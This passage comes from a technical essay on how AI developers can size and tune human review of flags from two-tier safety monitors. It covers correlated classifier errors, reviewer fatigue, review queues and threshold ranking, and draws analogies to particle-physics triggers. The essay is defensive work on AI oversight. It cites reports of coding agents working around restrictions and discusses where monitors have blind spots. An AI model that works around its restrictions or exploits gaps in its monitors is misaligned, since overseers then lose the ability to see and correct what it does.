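*f*₂ = 0.004 / 0.085 ≈ 0.047

The second stage therefore kept about 89% of the overeager actions that reached it and only 4.7% of the harmless ones. In the sample of normal work, the first stage flagged about 850 of the 10,000 actions, and the second cleared all but about 40. *r*₂ was higher on the synthetic data leaks, at 96%.

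A second tier cannot raise recall, because overall recall is the product of the two tiers' rates and neither rate can exceed one. Even with a perfect second tier, auto mode's recall would have been the first tier's 93.4%. That is a good reason to make the first tier lenient, as Anthropic did, and let the second remove false alarms.

The same rates show how much each tier improves the odds that a flagged item is harmful, meaning the ratio of harmful items to harmless ones:

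odds after both tiers = odds in the stream × (*r*₁ / *f*₁) × (*r*₂ / *f*₂)

In auto mode, the first stage multiplies the odds that a flagged action is dangerous by about 11 and the second by about 19, for a combined factor of a little over 200. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, about two thirds of the flags would be correct, but if only one in 100,000 is dangerous, about one flag in 500 would be correct.

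### Two tiers on the invented stream

Suppose that the first tier passes 95% of the harmful outputs in the invented stream and 1% of the harmless ones, and that the second passes 90% and 0.5% of what it receives. These rates are also invented. On an average day, the numbers are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first tier | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
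| Flagged by both tiers | 85.5 | 500 | 585.5 |

The reviewers receive about 585 flags a day, of which about 86 are harmful, a precision of about 15%. If they choose their daily 300 at random, they will find about 44 harmful outputs a day, compared with one every four days with the single filter.

The second tier reads about 100,000 outputs a day, a little over one a second. This is 1% of the stream, so using a reasoning model here costs about a hundredth of what it would cost to run it on every output, plus the small cost of the first tier.

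The number of flags is still almost twice what the staff can review. To cut it to 300 without losing any more harmful outputs, the second tier would have to pass no more than about 0.21% of the harmless outputs it receives. Even the assumed 0.5% is hard to achieve. At the 4.7% that auto mode's second stage achieved, there would be about 4,700 false flags a day. Auto mode didn't need a lower rate, because its false positives usually only make the agent try again and don't take up anyone's time.

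### When both tiers make the same mistakes

The calculation depends on measuring the second tier's rates on the outputs that the first tier passes on. A developer who tests each monitor separately on ordinary traffic and then multiplies the results assumes that the two make mistakes independently, which is rarely true. The harmless outputs that the first tier passes on are those that most resemble harmful ones, so they are likely to be hard for the second tier too.

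Suppose that the 0.5% came from such a separate test. The second tier would then flag about 50,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless outputs if it read them all. If its mistakes were independent of the first tier's, only about 500 of those outputs would also have a flag from the first. If the first tier had flagged every one of them, all 50,000 would reach the reviewers. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the two tiers' verdicts on harmless outputs. With *g* as the second tier's false positive rate on the whole stream:

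overall false positive rate = *f*₁*g* + ρ √( *f*₁(1 − *f*₁) *g*(1 − *g*) )

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the overall rate of false flags from 0.005% to 0.075%, or about 7,500 a day instead of the 500 the developer expected.

A mix of different kinds of traffic is enough to produce such a correlation. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the windowed probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions and 0.7% of ordinary short requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% and 0.3%. Suppose 2% of 10 million harmless requests are security questions and the rest are ordinary short ones. Multiplying the two monitors' average rates predicts that both will flag about 470 of the same requests. But even if their mistakes are independent within each kind of traffic, both will flag about 2,100, and nine tenths of these will be security questions.

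Two tiers that miss the same harmful outputs lose fewer in total than two that miss different ones, so shared blind spots raise combined recall. If the tiers had recalls of 95% and 90% when tested separately, their combined recall would be 85.5% if their misses were independent and 90% if they overlapped completely. At a correlation of 0.1, the tiers catch less than one more harmful output a day, but raise 7,000 extra false flags. When misses overlap, making the first tier more lenient also recovers few harmful outputs, because the second tier will reject many of the extra ones it passes on.

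New information can help the second tier avoid repeating the first tier's false alarms. For example, a spray of particles that looks like an electron in the coarse calorimeter data must also have a suitable track to pass the High-Level Trigger. Auto mode's second stage has no new information, only more time to reason, yet it clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives. Reasoning alone can therefore remove much of the overlap between the two stages' mistakes.

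When each safeguard can instead stop harm without the other's agreement, their miss rates multiply if their mistakes are independent, and shared blind spots seriously weaken the protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Anthropic pairs the auto mode classifier with a probe that scans incoming files and web pages for planted instructions. The classifier never sees that material, so it can't be directly deceived by text that slips past the probe.

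OpenAI's test results suggest how large the overlap can be. The company reports the monitor's recall for each subject overall and separately for users' prompts and the model's answers. The overall figure is higher than both of the others, so the monitor probably counts as successful if it catches either the prompt or the answer. For biology, it missed 12.3% of prompts and 10.3% of answers. If the figures cover the same conversations and the misses were independent, it would have missed both in only 1.3% of cases, but the overall miss rate was 5.2%. For cybersecurity, it missed 25.1% of prompts and 20.2% of answers, which would give 5.1% under the same assumptions. The overall miss rate was 19.4%, so checking the prompts as well as the answers raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points.

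## Human reviewers and the size of the budget

People review whatever passes both tiers. The hypothetical developer's staff can review 300 outputs a day, and in the calculations so far they judge every one correctly. A similar assumption is safe for ATLAS's recording capacity, because a disk stores the last event of a shift as accurately as the first. But people get tired, hurry when there is a lot to read, and may stop expecting harm if they rarely see any. The number of outputs they can review in a day is therefore only an upper limit on the output budget.

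### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research company hired them for a coding study, in which they worked with the agent and approved or rejected its actions. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.)

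143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode's two-stage classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in this table follow from those:

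| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who reads only what the automatic filters have flagged adds another tier, and the overall recall is the product of the recall at each tier. If stopping a command had required both the classifier and the tester to object, the combined recall would have been 137 out of 1,053, or 13%. A review team would probably do better, because someone who knows that a classifier has flagged an item has a reason to look at it closely. Asking the testers to check the 116 commands the classifier had allowed would have achieved little, since they caught only six of them.

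The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either side on these prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If they did not choose the moment at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

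Still, other evidence suggests that people pay little attention to such prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% proves little by itself, because most of the actions are harmless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who knew of none. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

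All of this concerns people who are busy with another task, such as a programmer whom a permission prompt interrupts. Reading flags is a reviewer's job, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a review team would perform.

### When judging is the whole task

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, came closer to dedicated review. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless by themselves. For example, an agent requested permission to send a file to an approved auditor after filling the file with data the user had told it not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

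| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions denied | Harmless actions denied | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe actions, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They knew that their task was to judge actions, and half the actions they judged were unsafe, compared with one per session in Anthropic's experiment. More information raised recall further. Recall was higher with the last display than with the log, but with only 20 people using each, the difference could be due to chance.

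Better displays also took about twice as long to read, which matters when reviewers' time is fixed. Suppose that 15% of flags are harmful, as in the two-tier example, and that the volunteers' rates and median times apply. In an hour, a reviewer could judge about 220 short descriptions and find 15 harmful outputs, or judge about 108 of the fullest displays and find 12. The faster reviewer finds slightly more but wrongly clears 18 harmful outputs, compared with four for the slower reviewer. The short descriptions may still be the better choice if there are many unread flags and the developer can return to a cleared flag later. If clearing a flag is final, or if there are few flags to read, the fullest display is better.

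Setting a budget of 300 reviews a day therefore also means deciding how long each review should take. CMS faces a similar choice between storing more events and storing larger ones.

### When harm is rare

OpenAI has an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, much like auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would otherwise have needed the user's approval. The reviewer denied seven of the 720, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only three cases. If the reviewer was right, a user answering all 720 requests would have found about one in a hundred worth refusing.

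People often miss things that are this rare. In laboratory experiments, participants search for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first such test of prevalence, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

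Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at the hospital.

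The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so the cause is less certain. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't easily explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. The radiologists would have noticed if enough cancers had been added to the clinic's cases to raise prevalence there to 50%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that low prevalence makes people want more evidence before they report a target, but does not reliably make them worse at telling targets from other objects. This shift in threshold averaged 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and professionals were as susceptible to it as novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a sign that publication bias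 may have inflated the average.

This gives a developer another reason to want precise filters. The precision of the last automatic tier is the prevalence of harmful outputs among those the reviewers see. In the invented stream, fewer than one in a thousand flags was harmful after the single filter, compared with about one in seven after two tiers. Since the shift in Caruso and colleagues' data grows with the gap in prevalence, the second tier should make reviewers more alert as well as save them time.

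The effect may not carry over to text, and it could even reverse. Finding a tumour is a search, while deciding whether an answer is harmful is closer to sorting items into categories. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which people who received no feedback widened a category as its members became rarer. Reviewers who behave like this would start to call milder outputs harmful, which would increase false alarms rather than misses. Feedback after each decision tends to make people report too little instead, because it keeps confirming that most items are harmless.

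Airports try to counteract the low-prevalence effect by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. An AI developer could put known harmful outputs in the review queue, which would also measure how many the staff catch. However, such insertions have a mixed record of raising recall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen every case, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Inserting tests and having two people review each item also both use up the review budget. If one item in ten is a test, only 270 of the 300 reviews go to real flags, and if two people read every flag, the staff can cover only 150.

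### Hours of reading

The belief that attention fades during a long watch dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory studies have often found the same decline, but the largest study of professionals at work did not. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women, read by 360 specialists for England's screening programme. The specialists found as many cancers towards the end of 200 cases as at the beginning, even without a break of 20 minutes or more.

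Their average time per case did fall, from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. They appear to have raised their threshold as they went along, but it started so low that the women they stopped calling back mainly had minimal signs of cancer. Norwegian radiologists also became quicker and called back fewer women, yet the number of cancers they found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the Norwegians may have started from a threshold at which any further rise leads to more missed cancers.

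The English specialists set their own pace and chose when to rest, but airport screeners have to work while passengers keep arriving. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed airport screeners for four months. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, but 22 of the screeners had permission to continue for up to an hour. Their detection rate for the fictional weapons held steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, they sped up, and their detection rate fell as the session went on. Over the whole study, they detected almost the same share on average as 19 colleagues who kept to the usual limit (85.5% against 85.7%), partly because high workloads were uncommon.

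In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues summarise, screeners who saw more than 5.4 images a minute had their detection drop from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Detection did not drop at lower image rates.

Evidence on whole shifts is less consistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors occurred on average about nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no significant difference between night and day in how often emergency reports needed correcting. The night staff wrote fewer reports, about 20 an hour instead of 26, and had long rest periods around their shifts. Pace could explain much of this disagreement, which is a reason to be careful about how many flags each reviewer must handle in an hour.

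### When more reviews find less

If a heavier workload lowers detection enough, a team can find more harm by reading less. Suppose that reviewers who read *n* flags in a day detect a share 0.9 − 0.002*n* of the harmful outputs among them. These numbers are invented. With a precision of *p*, the number of harmful outputs found is:

yield = *p* × *n* × (0.9 − 0.002*n*)

Reading one more flag offers another chance to find harm but slightly reduces detection on all the others. The two effects balance when 0.9 − 0.004*n* = 0, or *n* = 225. At a precision of 15%, the results are:

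| Flags reviewed | Detection rate | Harmful outputs found |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75% | 8.4 |
| 150 | 60% | 13.5 |
| 225 | 45% | 15.2 |
| 300 | 30% | 13.5 |

With this curve, the staff find no more in 300 reviews than in 150, and the best budget is three quarters of their capacity.

The result assumes that the detection rate in the formula applies to every review of the day, as it would if people with a large quota hurried from the start. If they instead begin fresh and gradually tire, 0.9 − 0.002*n* might describe only the *n*th review. Each extra review would then add a little to the total without making the earlier ones less accurate, so 300 reviews would find about 27 harmful outputs and 225 about 23. Such tiredness is a reason to read the most important flags first, but not to stop early unless the time has a better use.

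If detection starts at 90%, it must fall by more than 0.15 percentage points per review for the peak to lie below 300 reviews. The busy airport screeners lost seven points over at least 160 images, or about 0.04 points per image, which is well below that rate. The testers in Anthropic's experiment exceeded it, losing about 12 points over 50 prompts, but they were not doing dedicated review. The airport and mammography results suggest that a well-run team could use most of its capacity. A developer could test this by varying the daily quota and comparing how many inserted test items the staff catch.

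### Waiting for a reviewer

Even reviewers who never tired would need some spare capacity, because flags arrive irregularly. Large social media companies have the same problem with user reports and suspicious posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) used queueing theory and simulation to study how Facebook should run a review system with thousands of reviewers.

In the simplest model of a queue, flags arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and the staff take flags in order, around the clock. The average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is:

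mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity for 300 reviews a day and 270 flags arriving, the average wait is one thirtieth of a day, or 48 minutes. With 297 flags, which is 10% more, the average wait is ten times as long, a third of a day or 8 hours. Staff can't use an hour without flags to review flags that haven't arrived yet. When a burst comes later, they can clear the backlog only with the capacity left over after handling new arrivals, which is three reviews a day at 297 arrivals.

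The formula gives the budget for a tolerable delay. If flags must leave the system within an hour on average, capacity has to exceed arrivals by 24 a day, so the filters may pass on at most 276 flags a day. If two hours are acceptable, they may pass on 288. The two-tier example produced about 585 flags a day, which exceeds capacity, so the delay has no stable average. The backlog would grow by 285 flags a day and reach about 2,000 within a week, unless someone discarded flags or chose which ones to read.

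Level-1's losses from dead time rise steeply near its readout limit for much the same reason. Unlike a collision, flagged text can wait for review, but the harm may continue in the meantime, for example if the user of a flagged account is still working on a cyberattack.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) presents an algorithm that accounts for this delay when choosing which posts to send to human reviewers. It weighs the losses from misclassifying posts, leaving posts unreviewed, and congesting the review queue. A flag that is worth reviewing when the queue is short may therefore not be worth adding when it is long.

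Reviewers can't use the same spare time both to respond quickly and to read more carefully. A team that could review 300 flags a day but receives only 225 has an average delay of about 19 minutes. If the staff use the free time to read each flag more slowly, their capacity falls towards 225 and delays grow. A developer that wants both has to allow time for each, by hiring more people or by passing on fewer flags.

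### How many flags reach people at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use and disclosed how many flags it had produced. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. The system had no lightweight first tier at that time, because the model read almost every session in full.

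Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert and went to human reviewers. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the agents.

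OpenAI's staff had about seven alerts a day to review, from fewer than one session in 10,000. The invented developer's 300 reviews cover about one output in 33,000, so the two shares may be similar, but OpenAI's staff had far fewer cases to read. At seven a day, reviewers have time to investigate each alert properly, and fatigue and queues shouldn't be much of a problem.

A small number of alerts could also mean that the threshold was too high. OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with cases they would probably have missed. But it could not confidently estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in ordinary use. It also classed some behaviour as common, including agents working around restrictions, although "common" meant less than 1% of traffic. If such behaviour occurred in 0.1% of 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000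 cases, and the 1,000 cases that people reviewed could not have included most of them. OpenAI seems to have sorted cases by severity instead of selecting a fixed number for review.

By October, OpenAI had added more automatic filters to screen cases before they reached its staff. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, all before the human response.

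## Setting thresholds to fill the budget

In the invented stream, the two tiers pass on about 585 flags a day, and the staff can review 300. The developer can pick 300 at random or raise a threshold until about 300 remain. If reviewers recognise every harmful output they read, they find about 44 a day with the random selection and about 76 with the higher threshold. Physicists face the same choice when they write a trigger menu, and they generally raise the threshold for the events they most want to study.

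### From a permitted rate to a threshold

Budget-first tuning starts from the number of items a filter may pass on and works back to the thresholds. CMS physicists described such a procedure in *The CMS High Level Trigger*, before the LHC started up. At full intensity, the readout would accept 100,000 events a second. They divided this by three as a safety margin, which left 33,000 for the planned Level-1 rules. They then gave each family of rules a share, such as 8,000 for electrons and photons, before looking for thresholds.

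The electron and photon family needed one threshold for single particles and another for pairs. Many combinations of the two produce the same total rate, so the physicists drew contour lines of equal rate on a graph with one threshold on each axis. They plotted recall on the same axes for W bosons, which can produce one electron when they decay, and Z bosons, which can produce two. They could then see which combinations had higher recall at the same rate.

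Thresholds set this way depend on how common a pattern is as well as how interesting it is. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 Trigger* (2013) lists the main rules from the 2012 run. The rule for a single electron or photon required at least 20 GeV and accepted 13,000 events a second. The rule for a single jet accepted 1,500 a second even with a threshold of 128 GeV.

An AI developer can set its threshold without knowing which outputs are harmful. It runs the filters on a recent day's outputs, sorts the second tier's scores, and puts the threshold just below the 300th highest. In practice it should aim for somewhat fewer than 300 outputs a day, because reviewers need spare capacity to keep the queue short.

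Before using a new filter, the developer can replay old traffic through it. CMS did something similar with simulated collisions for the run that began in 2022. According to *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023), physicists first weighted the simulated events to match the number of overlapping collisions in the previous run, and confirmed that the predicted rates agreed with the recorded ones. They then changed the weights to match the new conditions and estimated the rates again, to check that the rules would accept no more than 100,000 events a second.

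### Fixing the risk instead

A developer can also decide how much error to tolerate and accept the resulting workload. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues chose their probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, without counting the number of flags. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. *Cascade Learning by Optimally Partitioning* (2015) sets a minimum recall for a whole series of filters. Its algorithm starts with thresholds that catch every positive training example, then repeatedly adjusts whichever stage saves the most computing per lost detection, until recall falls to the minimum.

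Suppose the invented developer insists on 90% recall. It might reach this with a first tier that passes 97% of harmful outputs and 1.4% of harmless ones, and a second tier that passes 93% of the harmful outputs it receives and 0.7% of the harmless ones. The reviewers would then get about 1,070 flags a day. If they read a random 300 of these, they would find about 25 harmful outputs, a third of what they would find with thresholds that fit their capacity.

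The main argument for starting from the budget is that meeting a recall target doesn't help when flags go unread. Recall is also harder to verify than the number of flags, because measuring it requires a set of known harmful outputs that resemble the real ones.

The argument for starting from the risk is that the amount of harm a developer should tolerate does not depend on how many reviewers it employs. Under a fixed budget, reviewers are equally busy whether the filters catch 80% of the harm or 20%, and if traffic doubles, recall falls even though nobody chose to lower it. Fixing the risk also makes sense when the system blocks outputs automatically, since blocking them takes no reviewer time.

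Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the choice to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

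A developer can use the budget to set today's thresholds and the estimated recall to decide whether the budget is large enough. In the invented stream, reviewers find 76 harmful outputs in about 300 reviews, 86 in 585 and 90 in 1,070. Going from 300 to 585 reviews takes about 30 extra reviews for each additional harmful output found, and going from 585 to 1,070 takes about 100. Whether either increase is worth the money depends on how bad the outputs are.

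### Why the highest likelihood ratio comes first

Neyman and Pearson also worked out which items to select once the number of false alarms is fixed. Let *x* stand for everything the filters have computed about an output, such as its two scores. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability of seeing *x* when the output is harmful, and *b*(*x*) the probability when it is harmless. (For continuous scores these are probability densities.) The likelihood ratio is

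Λ(*x*) = *h*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)

It is 50 if a given pair of scores is 50 times as common among harmful outputs as among harmless ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma is that, among all rules that flag the same share of harmless outputs, none flags a larger share of harmful outputs than this one:

flag the output if Λ(*x*) > *t*

The developer chooses the cutoff *t* to produce the permitted number of false alarms. A lower cutoff produces more.

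The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that raises the same number of false alarms. The other rule must leave out some outputs above the cutoff and include some below it, and these two groups must contain the same number of harmless outputs. The group above the cutoff contains more harmful outputs per harmless one, so swapping it back in for the other group can only increase the number of harmful outputs caught. In the invented stream, a group of outputs with a ratio of 20,000 adds two harmful outputs for every ten false alarms, while a group with a ratio of 4,000 adds only 0.4.

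*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) puts the argument in economic terms. Adding outputs with scores *x* to the flagged set has a benefit of *h*(*x*) and a cost of *t* × *b*(*x*), where *t* is the price of a false alarm in units of detection. An output is worth flagging when the benefit exceeds the cost, that is, when Λ(*x*) > *t*. This is why the ratio of *h* to *b* matters rather than, for example, their difference.

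The lemma fixes the number of false alarms, while a review budget fixes the total number of flags, harmful ones included. The ranking is the same in both cases, because

odds of harm = odds in the stream × Λ(*x*)

and the odds in the stream are the same for every output. The outputs with the highest likelihood ratios are therefore also the most likely to be harmful, and the best 300 to review are the top 300 on either measure.

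The review queue should therefore use both tiers' scores. If two flags have the same score from the reasoning model but very different scores from the probe, the one with the higher probe score is usually the better one to review. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* summarises work by Hua and colleagues (2025) that applies the lemma to combining AI monitors under a limit on total cost.

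The proof assumes that *h* and *b* are known, but a developer has to estimate them, and may have very few real examples from which to estimate *h*. Neyman and Pearson also showed that the best rule for detecting one alternative need not be the best for another. A ranking that works well for cyberattacks may work badly for biological weapons, which is one reason to treat kinds of harm separately.

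### Severity and review time

Some harmful outputs do far more damage than others, and some flags take much longer to review. Neyman and Pearson's simple case doesn't account for these differences, because it counts every error of a given type equally. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) solves the corresponding problem for medical treatments and other scarce resources. The best policy ranks people by expected benefit divided by expected cost and treats them in that order until the budget runs out.

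They illustrate it with a hospital that has too few intensive-care beds. Admission raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for one type of patient, who stays 20 days, and by 5 points for another type, who stays 5 days. Giving 100 beds to the first type saves half a life a day on average. Giving them to the second type saves one life a day, although each patient benefits less.

For flags, the same rule becomes:

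priority = severity × probability of harm / minutes of review

Three invented kinds of flag show how much the ranking depends on what goes into it:

| Possible harm | Severity | Probability | Minutes | Severity × probability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening message | 1 | 60% | 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Biological weapon | 100 | 3% | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Cyberattack code | 10 | 20% | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |

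The weapon flags rank last by probability alone and first by severity times probability. They drop to second when that product is divided by review time, because a reviewer could spend an hour reading either 30 possible threats, with a total expected severity of 18, or four possible weapon cases, with a total of 12.

A developer may well find it absurd to put threatening messages first, in which case the severity numbers are wrong. With a severity of 200, the weapon flags would move to the top. The formula mainly makes the developer state its judgements openly. Kalashnov and colleagues also count only the benefit the treatment adds. Severity should therefore mean the harm a review can still prevent, which may be little if the user has already acted on the answer.

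Review times are uncertain too, so the formula should use the average time for each kind of flag. Suppose half the flags of one kind take 2 minutes, half take 18, and each is worth one point. The average time is 10 minutes, so the correct priority is 0.1. Averaging the two ratios, 1/2 and 1/18, would give 0.28 and push these flags much too far up the queue.

A ranking has the advantage that the budget affects only where the list ends. If a reviewer is ill, the remaining staff read less of the same list, and nobody has to recalculate the priorities. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) calls a simple version of this method "rank-and-cut" and notes that its loss has a limit. Staff cannot review a fraction of a flag, so some time may be left at the end of the day. Without other constraints, the resulting loss cannot exceed the value of the first flag that does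 not fit.

### When scores are poorly calibrated

A score is calibrated if it matches the true frequency of harm, so that one in five outputs scored 20% is harmful. Ranking outputs by one monitor's score does not require calibration, because a monitor that doubles every probability still puts the same 300 outputs at the top. Similarly, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) note in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* that when a language model passes difficult questions to a larger model, its uncalibrated confidence can be good enough for deciding which questions to forward, but not for predicting error rates.

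Calibration becomes essential once the formula includes severity. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Scores of 90% and 99% then correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. In the invented stream, harm is so rare that the true probabilities are about 0.009% and 0.099%. The raw scores rank the two outputs correctly by probability, but they make the second look only 1.1 times as likely to be harmful as the first, when it is really 11 times as likely. If the first output would do ten times as much damage, a developer using the raw scores would review it first, even though the second has a slightly higher expected harm under the true probabilities.

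The same problem arises when several monitors feed one queue. An overconfident monitor will fill the queue with false alarms and crowd out better flags from a more cautious one. Zellinger and Thomson observe that language models typically assign too high a probability to their answers, at least when the models have been trained to follow instructions.

Tied scores cause a different problem. On one set of multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini gave almost half of its answers a confidence of exactly 100%. If a second-tier monitor gave its top score to 500 outputs a day, no threshold would yield 300 flags. The optimal policy in Kalashnov and colleagues' paper accepts everything above the cutoff and a random fraction of the items exactly at it.

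Reviewers' verdicts can be used to recalibrate the scores. Zellinger and Thomson fit a logistic regression, a standard model that converts a raw score into a probability. But the verdicts cover only outputs that reached a reviewer, so they give little information about scores below the threshold.

### Random selection against higher thresholds

Physicists use "prescaling" to mean keeping only a fixed fraction of the events that satisfy a rule, regardless of their scores. The table uses invented rates to compare prescaling the 585 flags with two ways of raising a threshold.

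| | Prescale the flags | Raise the second threshold | Raise the first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier: recall, false positive rate | 95%, 1% | 95%, 1% | 85%, 0.44% |
| Second tier: recall, false positive rate | 90%, 0.5% | 80%, 0.22% | 90%, 0.5% |
| Outputs the second tier reads | 100,094 | 100,094 | 44,085 |
| Flags, harmful and harmless | 585 | 296 | 296 |
| Flags reviewed | 300 | 296 | 296 |
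| Harmful outputs found | 44 | 76 | 76 |

Prescaling does badly because it discards harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. About one in seven of the flagged outputs it leaves unread is harmful. Raising the second threshold instead removes about 290 flagged outputs, of which only nine or ten (one in 30) are harmful. This raises the precision of the remaining flags from 15% to 26%, which may also keep the reviewers more alert.

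Physicists use both methods, for different purposes. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* reports that rules for most physics analyses ran without prescaling, while CMS generally prescaled high-rate rules that collected events for calibration. A random sample of events is as useful for calibration as the full set, because physicists need typical events rather than rare ones. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* explains that operators can change the prescales while the detector is taking data, and can switch a rule off entirely.

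Prescaling does have one advantage for AI monitoring: the developer can estimate how many harmful outputs were among all the flags, including those nobody reviewed. If reviewers find 44 harmful outputs in a random 300 of the 585 flags, the developer can estimate that all 585 contained about 86. If it raises a threshold instead, it learns nothing about the excluded flags unless it also sends a few of them to reviewers.

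Raising the first threshold appears to be the best option in the table, since it finds as much harm and cuts the second tier's reading by 56%. But the calculation assumes that the second tier's recall and false positive rate stay the same when the first tier becomes stricter. Both would probably change, because the outputs that pass a stricter probe are harder to judge. Zellinger and Thomson describe the same effect when a small language model forwards only the difficult questions to a larger one.

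If the second tier's false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, there would be about 340 flags, and a random 300 of them would include 67 harmful outputs. If the second tier would have cleared every harmless output that the stricter probe removed, all 500 false flags would remain, and the reviewers would find about 40 harmful outputs a day, fewer than with prescaling.

Raising the second threshold does not depend on this assumption, because the second tier still receives the same outputs. A developer that wants the saving from a stricter first tier should remeasure the second tier's rates after the change, then adjust the second threshold.

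### Tuning the two thresholds together

Adjusting one tier at a time can miss the best combination. Luo (2008), in *Classifier Performance*, a patent on filters in series, notes that optimising each stage separately does not guarantee the best performance for the whole. Luo's method starts from any set of thresholds and calculates, for a small change at each stage:

slope = change in overall recall / change in overall false positive rate

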